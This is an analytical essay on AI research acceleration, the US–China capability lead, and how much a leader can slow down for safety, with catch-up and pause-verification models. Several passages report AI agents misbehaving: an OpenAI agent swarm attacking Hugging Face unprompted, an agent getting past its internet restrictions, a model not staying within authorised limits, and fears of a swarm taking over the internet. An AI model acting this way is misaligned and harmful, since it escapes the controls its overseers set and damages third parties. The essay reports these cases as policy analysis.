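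METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI, but thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Human researchers can change the pace without AI's help. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as other models' scores. Much of that acceleration came before AI could do much research. Anthropic also attributed Mythos's jump in capability to human work.

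Outsiders cannot check METR's judgement about the cause, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could hand others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If that is true, at least some of the speed-up comes from methods that followers do not yet have. That would favour the leader, whereas a speed-up shared by followers would shorten their lag. But Anthropic also has ordinary commercial reasons to keep its methods secret, so the redactions are only weak evidence that followers lack them.

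A doubling would widen a four-month leader's gap from 5 points to 10, compared with 20 in the fourfold example. The larger gaps in Forethought's simulation would require further acceleration.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027.

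Such extrapolations assume that the last and hardest parts of research will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones. In February 2026, Kwa simplified a model by the AI Futures group, which wrote *AI 2027*, and forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Most of the year's evidence came after his forecast and supports an earlier date. METR found that AI still contributed more by helping Anthropic's researchers than by working independently, though METR expected independent work to play a larger part soon.

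### What a growing lead would look like in the data

A follower's lag and capability gap should show whether it also sped up. Suppose a Chinese developer was seven months and about 9 points behind the American leader in October 2025, and the leader then doubled its pace. The table shows where the two would be a year later.

| What the follower does | Lag after a year | Capability gap after a year |
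|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 9.5 months | 24 points |
| Doubles its pace seven months later | 7 months | 17.5 points |
| Doubles its pace at the same time | 3.5 months | 9 points |

Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 looks most like the second row. But the lag would also have stayed near seven months if neither developer had sped up, in which case the gap would still be about 9 points. Distinguishing these cases would require scores for both developers on the same version of the same index. The 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis's index in November can't be used for this, because the scoring method had changed since August.

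Public models may not show the speed-up yet. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer, unreleased models. Automated research may therefore first widen the gap between the models a leading company has and the ones it sells. A follower could then stay the same distance behind the best public models while falling further behind the best unreleased ones.

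If the public gap did widen in late 2026, the cause could be automated research or a shortage of chips in China. Automated research would make the leader's scores rise faster than before, while a chip shortage would make the follower's scores rise more slowly. We therefore could not tell the cause from the size of the gap alone. Both could also happen together, since a follower short of chips would get less from automated research.

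METR has examined only Anthropic in this way, so its findings show how fast Anthropic is moving but not how much its lead has changed. Determining whether the speed-up is confined to Anthropic would require the same measurements at OpenAI, Google and a follower such as Zhipu, including their unreleased models.

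## What a lead is worth to a developer that wants to slow down

A developer with a lead can use it to get further ahead, or it can slow down and still stay in front. In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also noted that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face that summer without being told to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

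He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have studied how to prevent either. Today's models can do both. His version of pacing would still allow companies to train new models, but they would spend longer making each one safe, and outside evaluators would check the work.

### How much delay a lead can pay for

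Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. A six-month lead therefore allows six months of delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risks, so he also wants to lengthen the lead and eventually coordinate with China.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's November sequel combines domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. He also proposes requiring a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait itself, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will also postpone its next pretraining run beyond January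 if its security and safety work is not ready.

Anthropic had already made its own caution depend on its lead. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a lead is hard to achieve, because American companies have recently led Epoch AI's index for a median of about seven weeks at a time. The pledge therefore no longer applies in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks.

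The policy still lets Anthropic pause if it wants to, and the six-week delay it announced in November is an example. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead over China, but nearly all of a typical lead over another American company. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, so rivals have only the company's word that it slowed down.

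### The gap if the leader slowed

China's current lag does not show how the gap would change if America slowed down. To work that out, tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into those developed at home and those derived from American work. The homegrown capabilities could keep growing at their old pace, but the derived ones would slow too.

Two simple cases show how much a follower's dependence on the leader matters. In both, the leader is six months ahead and the follower has been progressing at the same speed. In the first, the follower is independent and continues at full speed after the leader slows. In the second, the follower gets half of its progress from the leader, and that half slows in proportion, so if the leader drops to half speed, the follower drops to three-quarters speed.

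| Leader's speed | Independent follower draws level after | Dependent follower draws level after |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 48 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |

The leader can give up six months of progress before an independent follower catches up, whether it loses that progress quickly or slowly. It can give up 12 months before a dependent follower catches up, so Amodei's limit is too strict if China relies heavily on American work.

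The table also applies to his proposed waiting period. Suppose a company would normally train a much stronger model every six months, and the wait added its full length to each cycle. The company would then move at 67% to 75% of its old pace, and a six-month lead over an independent follower would last 18 to 24 months. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

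These calculations assume that all the American companies slow down together, that the follower's own research continues at the same pace, and that nobody steals the leader's models. They also assume that a dependent follower slows immediately, although it would still have six months of American work to learn from.

The Hindustan Times compares a dependent follower to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Whether China is in that position depends on how good its own research is. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, a figure consistent with effective compute growing 12-fold a year. According to ChinaTalk, the institute thinks distillation lets Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap.

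If China's own research is 13 months behind but would continue at full speed, it would take 13 months to catch up with a leader that stopped and 26 months to catch up with one that slowed to half speed. Both figures are close to those for the dependent follower.

Blocking distillation to give America time to slow down would roughly double the visible lead, from six and a half months to 13, but China's own research would still catch up on the same date. Chip controls would delay that date because they slow the research itself. Blocking distillation would delay it only to the extent that Chinese laboratories use American models to improve their own research, as Anthropic alleges that Alibaba and Zhipu do.

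The estimate also depends heavily on the compute gap. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 times, far less than 16 times. At the same rate of growth, a 3.5-fold gap would produce a lag of about six months without any distillation. China would then closely resemble the independent follower, and a six-month lead would allow only six months of delay.

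Parrack thinks America can slow down without falling behind China. He estimates that an American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. The American laboratory could match the Chinese one's pace with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. This advantage would shrink if China pooled its companies' compute and America did not.

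ChinaTalk argues that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so a cut in compute sets a developer back less than one might expect. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a company that permanently halves its compute falls about 3.3 months behind where it would have been and stays that far behind. A company with a six-month lead would still be ahead. The delay could be longer once AI does most of the research, because fewer chips would then also mean fewer researchers.

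If American companies keep building but spend another six months testing finished models before release, Chinese companies have nothing new to distil during that time, so the true gap may stay the same or even widen. The delay gives people time to prevent misuse by the public, but it does not protect anyone from a model that escapes control inside the company or slow the development of the next model.

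### When copying fades

A follower can go on learning from a leader that has stopped, which the dependent case above leaves out. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, includes this. In each month,

follower's progress = own research + δ × capability gap

where δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes by learning from the leader. Learning is fast while there is a lot to copy and fades as the gap closes. If the follower's own research is steady, it reaches a stopped leader after

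months to catch up = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

where *u* is its copied progress divided by its own progress at the moment the leader stops. For a follower that is six months behind and gets half its progress by copying, *u* is 1 and δ is one-twelfth, so it catches up in 8.3 months. The simpler calculation gave 12.

If the leader runs at half speed instead, this follower never fully catches up. The gap shrinks from six months of ordinary progress to 2.2 months after one year and 0.8 months after two. The leader is now moving only as fast as the follower's own research, so the follower gains ground only by copying, and after two years there is almost nothing left to copy. Gan shows that, in general, the follower stays behind as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower could without copying.

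In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. For both figures to hold, the follower must get about 81% of its initial progress from the leader. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the 81% is not evidence about China. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a simpler version of the calculation gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

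Gan then estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe, such as losing control of its AI, while AI advances from automating programming to surpassing scientists in every field.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and continue safety research | 27% |
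| The leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% |
| The leader's government caps the monthly risk from its own AI | 97% |

The last row is worse than an unrestrained race because the cap slows the leader most near the end, when its AI is most dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up, with equally dangerous AI and less safety research. A country that wants to use its lead for safety may therefore do better to slow down early.

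The percentages are only illustrative. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader racing at full speed, and sets the benefit of safety research to match another of the group's guesses. The model therefore assumes that extra time is valuable, so the results are not evidence of that. The results also assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both. With a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under that assumption and 79% if each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes.

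### A pause that gets harder to police

If both countries paused, the leader would no longer need to outrun its rival, but either could cheat. In Gan's example, their data centres keep growing during the pause. A follower that secretly resumed on the first day would take 12 months to catch the paused leader. It would take 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 months if it waited two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, even though the visible gap stays the same.

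Deterring cheating in a shorter time takes more monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. The pause can hold only while

time to respond ≥ temptation to cheat × cost of monitoring / gain from cooperating

Gan sets the gain at 1.5 and the cost at 27, and the payoffs imply a temptation of 0.383. With these values, the leader needs at least 6.9 months to respond, and it has that much time until almost 19 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Committing both countries to the same safety research would extend the agreement to about 25 months. All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes.

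No evidence supports the payoffs, and the dates are sensitive to them. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the simulation, the agreement works only between about month six and month ten. But the underlying problem depends less on the exact numbers, and an agreement that also froze data-centre growth would avoid much of it.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Even a careful calculation might not persuade a government to slow down. Qian found that people in Washington wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation so that America would feel comfortable slowing down, but their implicit target was simply a larger lead. When benchmarks show China behind, they worry about its engineers, electricity or data instead. China's engineers and electricity would not help it much during a slowdown. Qian points out that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers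 who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. And although China generates about twice as much electricity as America, power cannot replace the chips it lacks.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains which capabilities America must lead in, by how much or for how long. One way to answer is to start with how much time the safety work needs. If a government wants a year of delay, a six-month lead is enough against a follower that gets half its progress from America and slows when America does, but not against one that progresses independently. Knowing this would at least give an official a reason to stop asking for a larger lead at some point.

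Opponents of slowing down think it would hand the race to China. Trump says America cannot afford to lose its advantage because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Their case is strongest if a lead of a few months can become permanent, because a country that slowed too much could never catch up. If followers can always catch up cheaply, America could too, and falling behind for a while would do it less harm. Amodei replies that losing control of AI could also be catastrophic, and that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

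In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the advantage is larger than Amodei allows, especially if China would have to push the frontier forward itself. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everyone, since the fear of China would no longer apply.

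### Rivals after OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's setbacks in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of how far slowing down sets a developer back. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused training again after an agent got past its internet restrictions. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

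Its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By late November, Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's main index.

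OpenAI's pauses probably explain little of this. Training a frontier model takes months, so Anthropic and Google must have started some of these models before OpenAI paused, and the lead was already passing from one American company to another every few weeks. At 15 ECI points a year, a two-week pause sets a developer back about 0.6 points, too little for the index to detect. The shelved release affects public rankings more, but OpenAI still has the model, so it may have lost more in sales than in capability.

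OpenAI also paused because its agents had misbehaved, so the delays were due to accidents as much as to caution. Parrack argues that working at a steadier pace might avoid such accidents and take no longer overall. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many of the accidents OpenAI would have avoided by moving more slowly.

Chinese developers did not visibly gain from the pauses. Epoch AI estimated in autumn that GLM-5.3 was about as far behind as Chinese models have been on average. But new limits on renting chips and new defences against distillation arrived that autumn and could have hidden any benefit. Anthropic's six-week delay will be no easier to assess, because the postponed model is unlikely to appear until well into 2027.
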